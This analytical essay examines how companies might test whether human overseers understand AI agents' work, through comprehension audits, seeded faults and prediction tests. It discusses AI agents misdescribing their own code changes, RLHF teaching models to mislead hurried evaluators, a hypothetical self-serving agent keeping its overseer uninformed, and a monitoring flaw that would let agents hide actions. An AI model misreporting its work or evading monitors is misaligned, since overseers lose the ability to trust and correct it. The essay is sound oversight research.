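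The agent can also write or mark the questions. If it drafts them from its own account of the change, it will leave out whatever it didn't notice. Something similar has happened in tests of models. Anthropic publishes a report, called a system card, on the abilities and safety tests of each major model. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critical essay, quotes the card for Claude Opus 4.6 as disclosing that staff short of time used the model to debug the software that evaluated it. The card acknowledged that a misaligned model could influence the infrastructure meant to measure it. Another critic complained in *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1* that most of the card consists of Claude evaluating Claude with little or no human supervision. Those tests examined the model, not its overseers, but a company that built staff quizzes with the same tools would have the same problem.

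Finally, the agent can choose what the overseer sees. This form of help is the hardest to notice because everything the overseer reads may be true. If a change alters 60 files and the agent lists five that deserve human attention, an engineer can study those five, answer questions about them without help and pass honestly while knowing nothing about the other 55. Mitchell and colleagues argue that companies build agents to present their own activity on their own terms, and that experienced developers often treat an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it will do. They also describe anchoring, in which people are more likely to agree with a system's decision if they see it before forming their own. Even the comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose would let staff use AI to navigate and display their work, though not to analyse it.

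### A change with twenty facts

Suppose the agent's change has 20 checkable facts, such as which files it alters, how long an experiment may run before the software stops it, and whether all the tests passed. The summary gets 16 right and misstates four. For example, it gives the time limit as 30 minutes, but the code sets it to 300. The engineer reads the summary and remembers all of it without opening the code, while a colleague reads only the code.

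| Quiz | Engineer who absorbed the summary | Colleague who read the code |
|---|---|---|
| 20 questions, answers taken from the summary | 100% | 80% |
| 20 questions, answers taken from the change | 80% | 100% |
| The four misstated facts only, answers taken from the change | 0% | 100% |

The first quiz ranks the two people in the wrong order. The second ranks them correctly, but the engineer scores 80%, and many companies would pass her. The last row matters most because it covers the four facts where the change differs from what she thinks she is approving. She gets none of them right because she is confident of the wrong answers, while someone who had read nothing and guessed among four options would get about one right.

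A short quiz may miss the problem. If the company draws five of the 20 questions at random and takes the answers from the change, there is a 28% chance that none of them concerns a misstated fact, in which case she gets full marks. With ten questions the chance is 4%, but she still passes 71% of the time if the pass mark is 80%. Adding questions doesn't help much when the pass mark is no higher than the share of the summary that is correct.

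The company can learn more from which questions people miss. If ten engineers prepare from the same flawed summary, they will miss the same questions, whereas people who hadn't studied would miss different ones. Identical mistakes therefore point to the study material. A quiz whose answer key came from the summary would hide this, since nobody would be marked wrong.

Four errors in 20 is a far higher rate than usual, at least for short descriptions of code. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) examined 23,247 changes that five AI coding agents had proposed to open-source projects. They found that 406 of the descriptions, or 1.7%, clearly didn't match the code. The rate ranged from 0.4% for one agent to 8.7% for another. The most common problem, found in 45% of the mismatches they classified by hand, was a description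 that claimed changes the agent hadn't made.

The 1.7% comes from an automatic score. In a sample that the researchers labelled themselves, the score found only 55% of the real mismatches, and a quarter of its flags were wrong. It also counts partial mismatches as matches, so milder errors are probably more common. But project maintainers accepted only 28% of the mismatched changes, compared with 80% of the others, either because they noticed the problem or because the work was unfinished. That left 115 clearly misdescribed changes in the code, or about one in 200 of those proposed.

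### Misleading help without bad intent

An agent can mislead its overseer without having a motive to. This can happen when the two share a blind spot, like the misread instruction in the earlier example, or when training rewards explanations people like.

Many developers train models on human approval. People rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the developers adjust the first model to earn higher predicted ratings. Hurried raters will sometimes approve a clear, confident answer that is wrong, and training then reinforces whatever made it convincing, even though nothing in the process represents an overseer or any advantage in fooling her.

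Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured this effect in two small language models. In one task, a model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer, and evaluators had three minutes to judge whether it was right. Evaluators accepted 41% of the wrong answers before the approval training and 65% afterwards, although the model was hardly any more accurate. When the researchers used ratings from a public chatbot-comparison site instead, acceptance of wrong answers rose from 47% to 70%.

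The cause is clearer in the programming task, where evaluators could run each program on their own examples and wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The researchers imitated this by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests. After training, the model more often wrote programs that passed simple tests but were partly wrong, and the share of wrong programs that evaluators accepted rose by 18 percentage points. The size of the effect may be different for current systems, because the evaluators had tight time limits and the models are now very old. But the same incentive would exist wherever models are trained on hurried approval.

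Later research studies how explanations affect people, without repeating the training step. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati showed people eight hard science and mathematics problems with an AI system's answers. Half of the answers were wrong. The participants had finished high school but mostly couldn't solve the problems, which is roughly the position of an overseer whose system is more capable than she is. Each of five groups of 25 saw a different kind of explanation. The second column below is derived from the paper's published accuracy figures.

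| What people saw with each answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 61% | 53% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| The model's full reasoning text | 76% | 55% |
| A summary of the reasoning text | 65% | 52% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that ordinary explanations persuade people without informing them. Their own figures are more favorable, because an argument for the answer raised acceptance of right answers by 14 points and of wrong ones by only 5. Arguments for and against were best at exposing wrong answers, but with groups this small, a gap of 5 or 6 points could easily be due to chance.

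*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports another experiment, in which people without AI experience switched from their own first choice almost as often when the AI system was wrong as when it was right. After reading its text explanation, they switched 73.3% of the time when they had been right and the AI was wrong, and 76.7% of the time when they had been wrong and the AI was right.

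People may also prefer explanations that serve them poorly. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that users prefer and trust models that agree with them too readily, and *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) links training for warmth to the same fault. Lin and colleagues add that when answers are fluent, people stop checking once an answer sounds right instead of testing it against counterexamples.

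### A system that gains from an uninformed overseer

The more worrying possibility is that the system has a goal it could pursue more easily if its overseer knew less. Suppose the agent gets more access only when the engineer approves it. An agent that valued access would then benefit if she never learned the facts that would make her refuse.

A single quiz result couldn't show whether an AI agent misled an engineer in its own interest or made an innocent error, because either way the engineer holds false beliefs that came from the agent. The pattern across many changes might show the difference, since innocent errors should be scattered or cluster on technically difficult points, while self-serving errors would cluster on facts that would lead an overseer to restrict the system. Checking a few random facts is a fair defence against scattered errors but a poor one against errors concentrated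 on the few facts that matter most.

Whether current AI systems could sway an overseer depends partly on how persuasive they are. The best evidence on this is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first published June 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In most of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale, discussed it by text with an AI model or a human persuader, and rated it again. The AI models moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters did. The debaters included four world champions, and they had chosen the topics and been paid to prepare.

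The models' advantage was linked to how much information they gave. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited a model to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than the debaters, who had received extra coaching by then. Accuracy mattered much less. Inaccurate claims were as strongly linked as accurate ones to people's feeling that they had learned a lot, and people rarely sensed when their partner was making things up.

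This matters for the engineer because a long briefing from the agent could leave her feeling well taught even if it was wrong. But the participants were judging political questions and had nothing to check the claims against, whereas she can check the briefing against the code. The effect also faded from 12.9 points right after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later. Hackenburg and colleagues mention that misaligned systems might try to influence the people who audit them, but they didn't test this.

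In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues told models to argue for or against conspiracy theories and allowed them to lie. The models could substantially raise belief as well as lower it. Participants rated the models that argued for the conspiracies as more informative and more collaborative, and trusted AI more afterwards. So an overseer finding a briefing helpful is poor evidence that it was accurate. A later correction reversed the effect, but someone has to know that a correction is needed.

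### Is there a documented case?

There appears to be no documented case of an AI system helping its own overseers pass a comprehension check about that system, whether innocently or to its own advantage. The claim remains an inference from separate findings that staff rely on models to read models' work, that some AI-written descriptions are wrong, and that people often accept convincing errors. Nobody has published an experiment that combines them.

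Two cases come close to an AI system helping its own overseer pass a test. The KPMG partner used an AI tool to answer a test about using AI, but accounts don't show that the partner oversaw that tool. At Anthropic, Hume found that successive Claude models could pass his test for engineers who make AI models run faster. Those who passed would work on systems like the one that had helped them. But the test measured engineering skill and openly allowed AI, so a good score with Claude's help wasn't a failure of oversight.

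The lack of cases in which AI systems helped their overseers pass is weak reassurance, because few tests of staff understanding exist. Bodkin and colleagues know of no published assurance scheme at a leading AI developer that requires staff to demonstrate understanding before work can continue. An unintended failure of this kind would also be hard to notice, because the company would see only that staff had passed.

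### Learning from a different model

The engineer could prepare with a model from another company. The overseen system would then gain nothing from misleading her, and the second model might spot errors that the first one missed.

A second model's value depends on how often it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose each misses 20% of the faults in a set of changes. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same fault only 4% of the time. If both miss the same 15% of faults, the second model adds little. A company can measure this by giving both models changes with known faults and counting the faults that neither reports. Some overlap is likely even between models from different companies, because they learn from much of the same public text.

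The company should also keep the first model's summary away from the tutor. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) tested how models revise their answers after seeing other models' answers. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, a score for endorsing a particular wrong answer was 0.14 when the model saw no other answers. It rose to 0.33 when all the answers shown were wrong and fell to 0.09 when all were correct. A tutor that starts from the agent's summary may therefore adopt its four errors, which it would have a chance of finding if it started from the code.

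This still leaves the engineer dependent on a model, though a different one. When the two models disagree, she may be unable to judge which is right, but the disagreement at least shows her where to look.

### Taking the answers from the work itself

In the example, using a different source for the answers lowered the engineer's score from 100% to 80%. Anyone who can read the change can build such a key, and software can extract parts of it, such as the list of altered files, the value of a time limit or the test results, without any judgement.

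Other facts are harder to extract. *CodeFuse-CommitEval* (2025), a benchmark for checking descriptions of code changes against the code, includes instructions for a model to check whether the description matches what changed, whether the named files were altered, whether the stated scope is right, whether anything important is missing and whether anything is false. These are good topics for a quiz. But if a model writes the answer key, the key will omit problems the model misses, and if that model is related to the agent, it may miss the same problems the agent missed in its summary.

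An answer key that covers only expected errors is also too narrow. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) tested AI judges on answers drawn from source documents, some of which repeated a false claim that the researchers had induced. The judges sometimes flagged answers that had avoided that claim, which looked like false alarms. When people checked 25 of these answers against the original passages, 22 contained another real error, two were labelling mistakes and one was unclear. An engineer who reported a genuine fifth error missing from the key would also appear to have raised a false alarm, so a person should review unexpected answers before marking them wrong.

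Even a perfect answer key covers only what is in the change, which often leaves out the reasons for it. A tester who wants to know why the time limit is 300 minutes therefore has to ask whoever chose it. If the agent chose it, the agent's own explanation may be the only record of the reason.

### Predicting what the system will do

The overseer can also write down what the system will do in a new situation before anyone runs it, then check that prediction against the system's behaviour instead of a summary. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) notes that researchers often test explanations this way, by asking whether people can simulate the model's behaviour. It also reports that explanations people find very easy to follow can still lead them to inaccurate interpretations, which is a good reason to test predictions instead of asking whether an explanation was clear.

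Scores depend heavily on the choice of cases. If the agent does what it should in 95% of ordinary cases, an engineer who always predicts "it will do what it should" scores 95% without understanding the agent. With ten cases where it behaves well and ten where it fails, the same strategy scores 50%. Palod and colleagues balanced right and wrong answers for this reason. But a tester has to know about ten failures first, and people worry most about the failures nobody has found.

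The overseer would have to predict the system's behaviour without its help, since otherwise it could supply the forecast and she would learn to repeat it. Even an accurate prediction doesn't show that she knows what to do about the behaviour.

### Planting faults

A seeded-fault test measures the overseer's job most directly. The tester puts known errors into material, gives it to the reviewer and counts how many the reviewer finds. In a similar experiment, Wen and colleagues knew which outputs were wrong and recorded how often people approved them. By their figures, evaluators would have caught about six in ten wrong answers before the model was trained to win approval, and between three and four in ten afterwards.

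The results can also help estimate how many real faults the reviewer has missed. Suppose a change contains ten planted faults, and she finds six of them along with nine real ones. If planted and real faults are equally hard to find, she is catching about 60% of both. The change would then contain about 15 real faults, with six still undiscovered. But ten planted faults is a small sample, so her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 31% to 83%, which would put the number of real faults between 11 and 29.

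Real faults are probably harder to find than planted ones. If the agent's own model writes the planted faults, they will be kinds of error it can already recognise, and the test will not cover the kinds it misses. People should therefore write some of the faults or take them from past incidents. The engineer should also review some of the material without an assistant, to show what she would catch if the assistant made the same error as the agent.

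Bodkin and colleagues describe a related proposal called oversight red-teaming. An organisation instructs an AI system to subvert its research, for example by trying to sabotage experiments, and checks whether its oversight detects the attempt. The current proposal mainly tests automated monitoring, so an organisation could pass even if its staff understood very little.

### Whether people can do without AI explanations

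Many people who work on AI would say that overseers have to accept the dependence Selsam describes, because they cannot understand these systems without the systems' own explanations. An agent can produce more code in a night than an engineer can read in a week, so an engineer who refuses the agent's help will understand a tiny part of the work very well and the rest not at all.

There is evidence that the help works. *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection* (2025) reports that explanations from a language model improved people's ability to spot misinformation. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, programmers who asked their assistant for explanations scored about as well as those who had no assistant. The form of an explanation also seems to matter. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people given explanations that quoted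 the relevant evidence and showed how it led to the verdict relied on wrong advice no more than people given no explanation. Participants were fairly alert to reasoning that didn't fit the evidence. The researchers warn that such reasoning may be harder to spot with long or complex documents, and that more capable models may write more persuasive misleading explanations.

The argument from volume is convincing about how people should study, but it doesn't show that the explanation they study should also be the standard for judging whether they have understood. Much of the supporting evidence is also indirect. According to *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, the earlier experiments with wrong explanations measured how accurately people and AI performed together, not whether the people understood the model.

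Explanations tied to evidence would help the engineer with her change. If the agent's summary linked each of its 20 claims to the lines of code behind it, she could check them all in 40 minutes, at two minutes each, and would find that the time limit was 300, not 30. She would still learn nothing about changes the summary left out. Such omissions were the main problem in 22% of the faulty descriptions that Gong and colleagues classified.

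## Comprehension audits at AI developers

Before testing whether the engineer understands her agent's change, someone has to decide how much she needs to understand. Lin and colleagues call this minimum the Cognitive Integrity Threshold. For a particular job, it is the least understanding a person needs to keep the three abilities they say oversight requires: checking, rebuilding the reasoning and knowing when to stop. Someone below the threshold can still approve changes but no longer knows enough to refuse a bad one.

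Lin and colleagues describe the threshold in two ways that don't quite match. The body of their paper describes it as those three abilities. The abstract lists three "dimensions": the ability to verify outputs, software that keeps people thinking while they use it, and institutions that support both. Only the first is something a person has, so a company could provide the other two and still employ engineers below the threshold.

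They would have each organisation write down what people in a role must be able to explain, how to check it without AI assistance, and what failure looks like. For software engineers they suggest four unaided checks:

- walking through code and saying which conditions must always hold
- diagnosing a planted bug
- giving the reasons for an extension before writing it
- tracing the cause of a past incident

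Doctors might review patient charts that contain planted errors. A software team has fallen below the threshold when its only response to a fault is to hand the problem back to the agent.

Lin and colleagues want these checks to be periodic and light, and they warn that staff will treat them as a formality if the company rewards only speed. If a check shows that someone depends entirely on the AI, the company can redesign the work, narrow the person's role or move the responsibility to people who can handle it.

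They give no pass mark, no interval between checks and no rule for work that a person approved before failing a check. They also leave later research to establish which kinds of understanding matter most for oversight. The word "threshold" implies that oversight stops working at some point. If it declines gradually, setting a pass mark means deciding how much risk to accept.

### How an audit would work

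The comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose would fill many of these gaps for companies developing the most advanced AI. The auditors examine a sample of "contributions", which are pieces of research work that change the company's products or beliefs, such as a new dataset, a change to the training method, or an experiment and its conclusions. One contribution can include hundreds of code changes or agent runs. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results answers for all of it, including the parts an agent did.

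The depth of understanding they require depends on the subject:

| Required understanding | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Deep | Architecture and design, how the code behaves, and the process the team followed |
| Familiarity | Key findings and the analysis of results |
| Limited | The inside of the AI model and the root causes of its behaviour |

The team has to meet this standard collectively, so each important question needs at least one person who can answer it. If an expert leaves, the people who extend an important system get about two months to rebuild the missing knowledge.

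The process has six stages. Auditors learn the company's systems, much as a new engineer would, and then follow its code changes, experiments and releases. They select contributions, audit them and report their findings. The company responds, and a review board looks for trends across audits and checks the auditors' performance.

The team doesn't know about an audit while the auditors prepare. Once the auditors are ready, the company proposes who will attend the meeting, and the auditors can require others who did the work to come. The meeting must then take place within a period too short for the team to learn what it didn't know. If it isn't held in time, the grade is "Unable to Assess", which blocks the work until the meeting happens.

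The meeting resembles a thesis defence and lasts up to about 90 minutes. Staff may use AI assistants only to find and display their work, and must say when an answer relies on something they learned after finishing the work. The auditors restate each answer in their own words, which should help staff who are nervous or working in a second language.

Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the grading with two fictional audits, which Anthropic's Claude Fable model drafted and they edited. In one, a five-person team has built software that tries out many training settings and automatically sends the best result to other teams. Agents wrote about 70% of the code, and a person reviewed every change. The team lead explains the design well. Then an auditor asks how the software ranks a run that stops early. The lead says it leaves the run out, and the auditor asks to see the code that does this. A colleague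 opens the code and finds that the software fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs. An unfinished run could therefore rank first with scores for tests it never completed. Nobody in the room knows whether that has happened, and the team fails the audit.

In the other case, an engineer saw one benchmark score swing by six points, reran the test with a different random seed on a different machine, got the usual result and sent off the report. The engineer can list plausible causes of the swing but can't justify leaving out the first run. Bodkin and colleagues pass this team because they count the mistake as poor scientific judgement. Another auditor could reasonably conclude that someone who can't justify dropping a result doesn't understand the analysis.

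Grades depend on what the team understood when it approved the work. A team with a lesser gap in understanding gets a conditional pass and a deadline for filling the gap. After a failure, the company must pause all releases that depend on the work, including internal ones, until the auditors verify that the team has fixed the problem. An executive becomes responsible for the fix. If a unit fails repeatedly, it loses its authority to release anything, and the company must withdraw affected releases. Teams can appeal, but the restrictions stay in place during the appeal.

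### How many audits are enough

Auditors can't examine every contribution, so they need to know how many audits will probably reveal a problem. If a share p of contributions would fail, the chance that n randomly chosen contributions all pass is (1 − p)^n, and the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)^n. When 25% of contributions would fail, the chance that 17 audited contributions all pass is 0.75^17, or about 0.8%, which gives the 99% chance of at least one failure that Bodkin and colleagues report.

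They assume that every team that lacks understanding fails its audit. If half of these teams passed, only 12.5% of audits would end in failure, and the auditors would need 35 audits rather than 17 for the same 99% chance. With 17, the chance would be 90%. The last column below adds this case to their figures.

| Contributions whose teams lack understanding | Audits for a 50% chance of a failure | For 90% | For 99% | For 99% if half of those teams pass falsely |
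|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 | 182 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 | 90 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 | 35 |

The number of audits roughly doubles with each row. If nine in ten of the teams pass falsely, even the 25% row requires 182 audits. A company would then see very few failures and might take this as good news.

A run of passes is weaker evidence than it seems, even if auditors never pass anyone by mistake. If 16% of contributions would fail an audit, 17 audits would still all end in passes about one time in twenty. Auditors may also fail teams by mistake. If they fail 5% of the teams that understand their work, a company with no problem has a 58% chance of at least one failure in 17 audits, which would force it to pause a release.

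The formula also requires random selection and independent results. Bodkin and colleagues would pick some contributions at random and others because of warning signs, and would sensibly report the two groups separately. But results within a company are unlikely to be independent, since people who have been through an audit will tell their colleagues what to expect.

### Can a team stage a pass?

Bodkin and colleagues expect some teams to cram, or to use AI during the audit meeting. To discourage this, the researchers rely on short notice, a ban on AI-generated answers, and a promise that nobody will face discipline or a worse performance review because of an audit.

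They don't say how many days count as short notice, and a few days may be enough to cram. Shen and Tamkin's programmers picked up the basics of an unfamiliar library in about 25 minutes without an assistant. A team with two days and an AI tutor could learn a lot about its own code and pass honestly, but the understanding would come too late, as it did for the claims manager who crammed for her quiz.

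Auditors also look for evidence from the time of the work, such as decision records. AI agents can write these too, and a company that loses marks for missing records will presumably tell its agents to produce them. Logs of what people asked their agents are harder to fabricate afterwards. For example, a log will show whether an engineer asked the reason for a 300-minute time limit before approving a change. But once staff know that auditors read the logs, some will type good questions and ignore the replies.

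The promise not to punish anyone helps individuals be honest, but the team still has a lot to lose because a failure stops its release.

Follow-up questions are a better defence. In the fictional audit that ended in failure, the lead's first answer was fluent but wrong, and the problem came out only because the auditor asked to see the code and could tell that it contradicted the answer. Someone who had crammed from the agent's summary might have given the same wrong answer.

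The rule that AI may navigate but not answer would be hard to apply in that meeting, because an assistant asked where the software handles unfinished runs will probably show the right lines and also explain them. The company could avoid this by allowing only ordinary text search and holding the meeting in a room without phones or earpieces.

### Auditors who prepare with AI

Auditors also have too much to read. If a contribution consists of 200 code changes of 600 lines each, and an auditor can read 200 lines of unfamiliar code an hour, reading all of it would take 600 hours. The pilot that Bodkin and colleagues plan allows about 45 hours of auditor time for each audit, so the auditors will have to rely on an AI system to pick out what matters.

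If the team and the auditors both learned about the contribution from the company's model, they will both miss whatever it left out. For example, if the model never mentioned how unfinished runs were scored, the auditors won't ask about it. A deceptive model under oversight could shape both the questions and the answers. Every auditor could still truthfully say, as the rules require, that the grade reflected their own understanding.

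Using another company's model would reduce the risk but may not be possible. When two outside researchers reviewed OpenAI's internal monitoring in the summer of 2026, they worked on devices that OpenAI issued and kept on its premises, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Auditors under similar rules may have only the company's own models to help them.

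The auditors could instead draw a few files at random, read them without AI and write some of the questions before asking any assistant what is important. This would take perhaps a day per audit. It wouldn't cover the whole contribution, but neither the team nor the model could predict the questions. The review board, which is supposed to watch for auditors who rely too heavily on AI, could plant a fault in a contribution and see whether the auditors ask about it.

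### What open-source projects show about human review

Auditors also need a way to decide which contributions to examine more closely. One possible sign is how much attention other people paid to the code. Bodkin and colleagues measured this in 2,135 public code repositories belonging to 224 organisations that work on AI. They compared the first three months of 2024, before coding agents were common, with the nine months to June 2026. They counted a change as reviewed if a person other than its author had formally reviewed it within eight weeks.

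| Type of change | Reviewed by a person, early 2024 | Reviewed, June 2026 | Comments per 1,000 lines, early 2024 | Comments, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detected AI use | 77% | 79% | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| Detected AI use | none found | 71% | none found | 1.4 |
| From accounts that submit changes in bulk | 49% | 20% | 1.8 | 0.8 |

Accounts in the last row had at least 300 changes accepted in a single quarter. The comment rates cover only changes that a person reviewed. By the end of the period, about 17% of all submitted changes had traceable signs of AI use. That is a minimum, because many tools leave no trace.

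People reviewed ordinary changes about as often as before but left half as many comments per line, mostly because the changes got longer. By the study's counts, the average reviewed change without detected AI use grew from about 370 lines to 600, while the number of comments on it fell from about 1.5 to 1.1. The study also counts automatically generated files, which people would not normally comment on.

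The sharp drop in the last row comes mostly from a change in which projects the study counts. In the 332 repositories that were active throughout, people still reviewed 44% of bulk changes in June 2026. The gap between changes with and without AI also nearly disappears when the researchers weight repositories by their number of regular contributors, so a few very busy projects probably account for much of that gap.

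Review data are weak evidence of understanding, even when the trend is real. A reviewer can approve a change without reading it, and the fictional team that failed its audit had a reviewer for every change. A lack of comments may mean that the code was clear, or that an AI reviewer had already caught the small mistakes. The figures also exclude the person who wrote the change, whom an audit would question first. Bodkin and colleagues accept that neither steady nor falling review rates show how well staff understand the code.

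The trade publication LeadDev surveyed 377 engineers and team leaders in the United States and Europe. According to Inc. Russia, 82% said that staff still checked most or all AI-written code by hand, but 58% grasped only its general purpose. Only 26% were confident that they understood it as well as code written by a person. Respondents were judging their own understanding, so their actual understanding could be better or worse.

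### Objections

Bodkin and colleagues plan a pilot of 22 audits, which would take two full-time auditors about three months, or 1,000 hours in total. The company's staff would spend about 150 hours, 132 of them in meetings, not counting the time needed to train the auditors and give them access. That is about seven staff hours per audit, which a leading AI company can easily spare. If the audits wrongly passed half of the teams that should fail, and the company wanted the 35 audits a quarter from the earlier example, it would need about three full-time auditors.

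Those hours don't include the time staff would need to understand their agents' work in the first place, which is the larger burden. Anthropic has predicted that if people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, human review will hold back AI development. A company that accepted binding audits would be agreeing to work no faster than its staff can follow. Some AI researchers would rather automate the whole research process without people inspecting it. Bodkin and colleagues reply that even these researchers admit they haven't solved the safety problems.

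Independence is harder to arrange, because an internal auditor may come under pressure to approve a release and an external one may depend on the company for income or access. Bodkin and colleagues recommend mandatory external audits in which the company doesn't choose the auditor. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, but Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the arrangement is voluntary and that Anthropic pays its first such evaluator, Accenture, directly. Anthropic and Accenture already had a joint business group. A group of evaluators has published an open letter arguing that nobody should assess a company with which they have other significant business.

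Competition will also tempt companies to weaken the audits. A company that pauses a release for two weeks because a team couldn't answer questions may lose customers to one that didn't ask any. Bodkin and colleagues reply that companies also have an interest in keeping track of their own systems, and that rules binding all competitors would be the best protection. I put little weight on the first point, because the benefits of understanding come later and are less visible than those of releasing early.

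The audits might also turn staff into scapegoats. The researcher Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where a person takes the blame for a system they couldn't control. Bodkin and colleagues answer that responsibility is collective, that the rules forbid retaliation, and that nobody has to explain something the field as a whole can't explain. In a three-person team, though, everybody will know whose answer failed. Lin and colleagues would go further and move responsibility to whoever designed a job that nobody could do with understanding. Making an executive responsible for fixing a failure is a step in that direction.

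Supporters also expect some benefit before any audit takes place. In a 1996 experiment that Bodkin and colleagues cite, people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more carefully.

### What the rules require and developers publish

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Companies must enable overseers "to properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system, interpret its output, override it and stop it. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and medicine, but an agent that writes research code inside an AI company isn't obviously one of them. The article also doesn't say how to test whether an overseer understands the system. Mitchell and colleagues make a similar criticism of oversight rules in general, which list what overseers must do with little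 attention to whether people can realistically do it.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways of testing compliance. An inspector could use a checklist, with items such as whether the overseer has had adequate training and whether the system has a stop button. Or researchers could have overseers monitor a system for a set time and record whether they catch its errors and override it when they should.

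Checklists take little effort, but a company can satisfy one without any overseer understanding anything. KPMG Australia's 100% completion rates for its compulsory courses would meet a checklist's training requirement. Experiments measure what matters, which is whether overseers catch faults, but they need skilled researchers, their results may not carry over to another workplace, and it is unclear whether companies should repeat them after every update. Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and running an experiment when the result isn't clear. But a checklist can give a clear result that is wrong, and then no experiment would follow. Comprehension audits fall between the two. They question staff about their actual work and take a few dozen hours each, but they test whether people can explain the work, not whether they catch its faults.

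Nuclear plant operators and pilots must pass tests before they can work. Bodkin and colleagues point out that engineers understand reactors and aircraft much better than anyone understands AI models, so those exams can't simply serve as a template. Anthropic and OpenAI both hold certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, but the standard covers management processes, not what staff know.

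*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) proposes more than a dozen measures of how far AI has automated AI research and how this affects oversight. It defines oversight as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it, and the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight the work needs and the oversight it gets. Automation could narrow this gap, because agents leave detailed logs and free up people's time for checking, but it could also widen it, because agents produce more work to check and people lose touch with the details.

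They suggest that companies track oversight by first recording how often AI takes part in high-stakes decisions, how researchers spend their time, and what AI systems are permitted to do. Counting attempts by AI systems to subvert the research takes more effort, and looking back at defects to see how reviewers missed them takes the most. None of these five measures tests whether a person can explain the work. Bodkin and colleagues also object that nobody knows what value of such a measure should make a company stop, whereas an audit ends in a grade with consequences. The measures and audits would work well together, since the measures could show auditors where to look and the audit results could show which measures track understanding.

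AI developers publish less than this. Anthropic has reported that AI at least collaborates on more than 90% of its research work, and OpenAI has reported how often people had to intervene in its agents' tasks. Of the two companies' figures, the number of interventions comes closest to measuring staff understanding, but an engineer may intervene because she read the code and saw a flaw, or only because the program crashed. Neither company has named a level at which it would slow down.

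### Nobody seems to have tried one

There appears to be no public record of an AI developer piloting a comprehension audit. The nearest case is a review of OpenAI's monitoring, which ran from 21 July to 11 August 2026. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety nonprofits, each sent one researcher, who had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. The researchers found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws that affected its live safeguards, though the evaluators hadn't verified this.

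This review shows that a company can give outsiders the access an audit needs, at least for three weeks. But it examined the monitoring system, and the published account doesn't mention testing whether the staff understood that system. OpenAI received a 61-page report and had the right to redact sensitive information from the public summary. If a comprehension audit had the same terms, the public might never learn that a team had failed.

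Bodkin and colleagues propose a pilot with no binding consequences. It would count as a success if the auditors agreed on at least 90% of their ratings, finished their preparation in time for 90% of audits and held 90% of meetings on schedule. With 22 audits, the pilot would have a 90% chance of finding at least one failure if 10% of contributions should fail, but only a 68% chance if half of the teams that should fail passed anyway.

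Two auditors who each marked a random 5% of topics as inadequate and passed the rest would agree about 90% of the time, so the target for agreement is easier to meet than it looks. Bodkin and colleagues should use a statistic that corrects for agreement by chance.

They also admit that if the pilot finds no gaps, it can't show whether the staff understood their work or the audits failed to detect ignorance. The organisers could settle this by including some people who are known not to understand the work. For example, three engineers from another team could study a contribution for two days with only an AI tutor, then attend the meeting as if they had done the work. The auditors wouldn't know which meetings these were. If the three engineers passed, the company would learn that two days of cramming can be enough to pass the audit, before any release depended on one.
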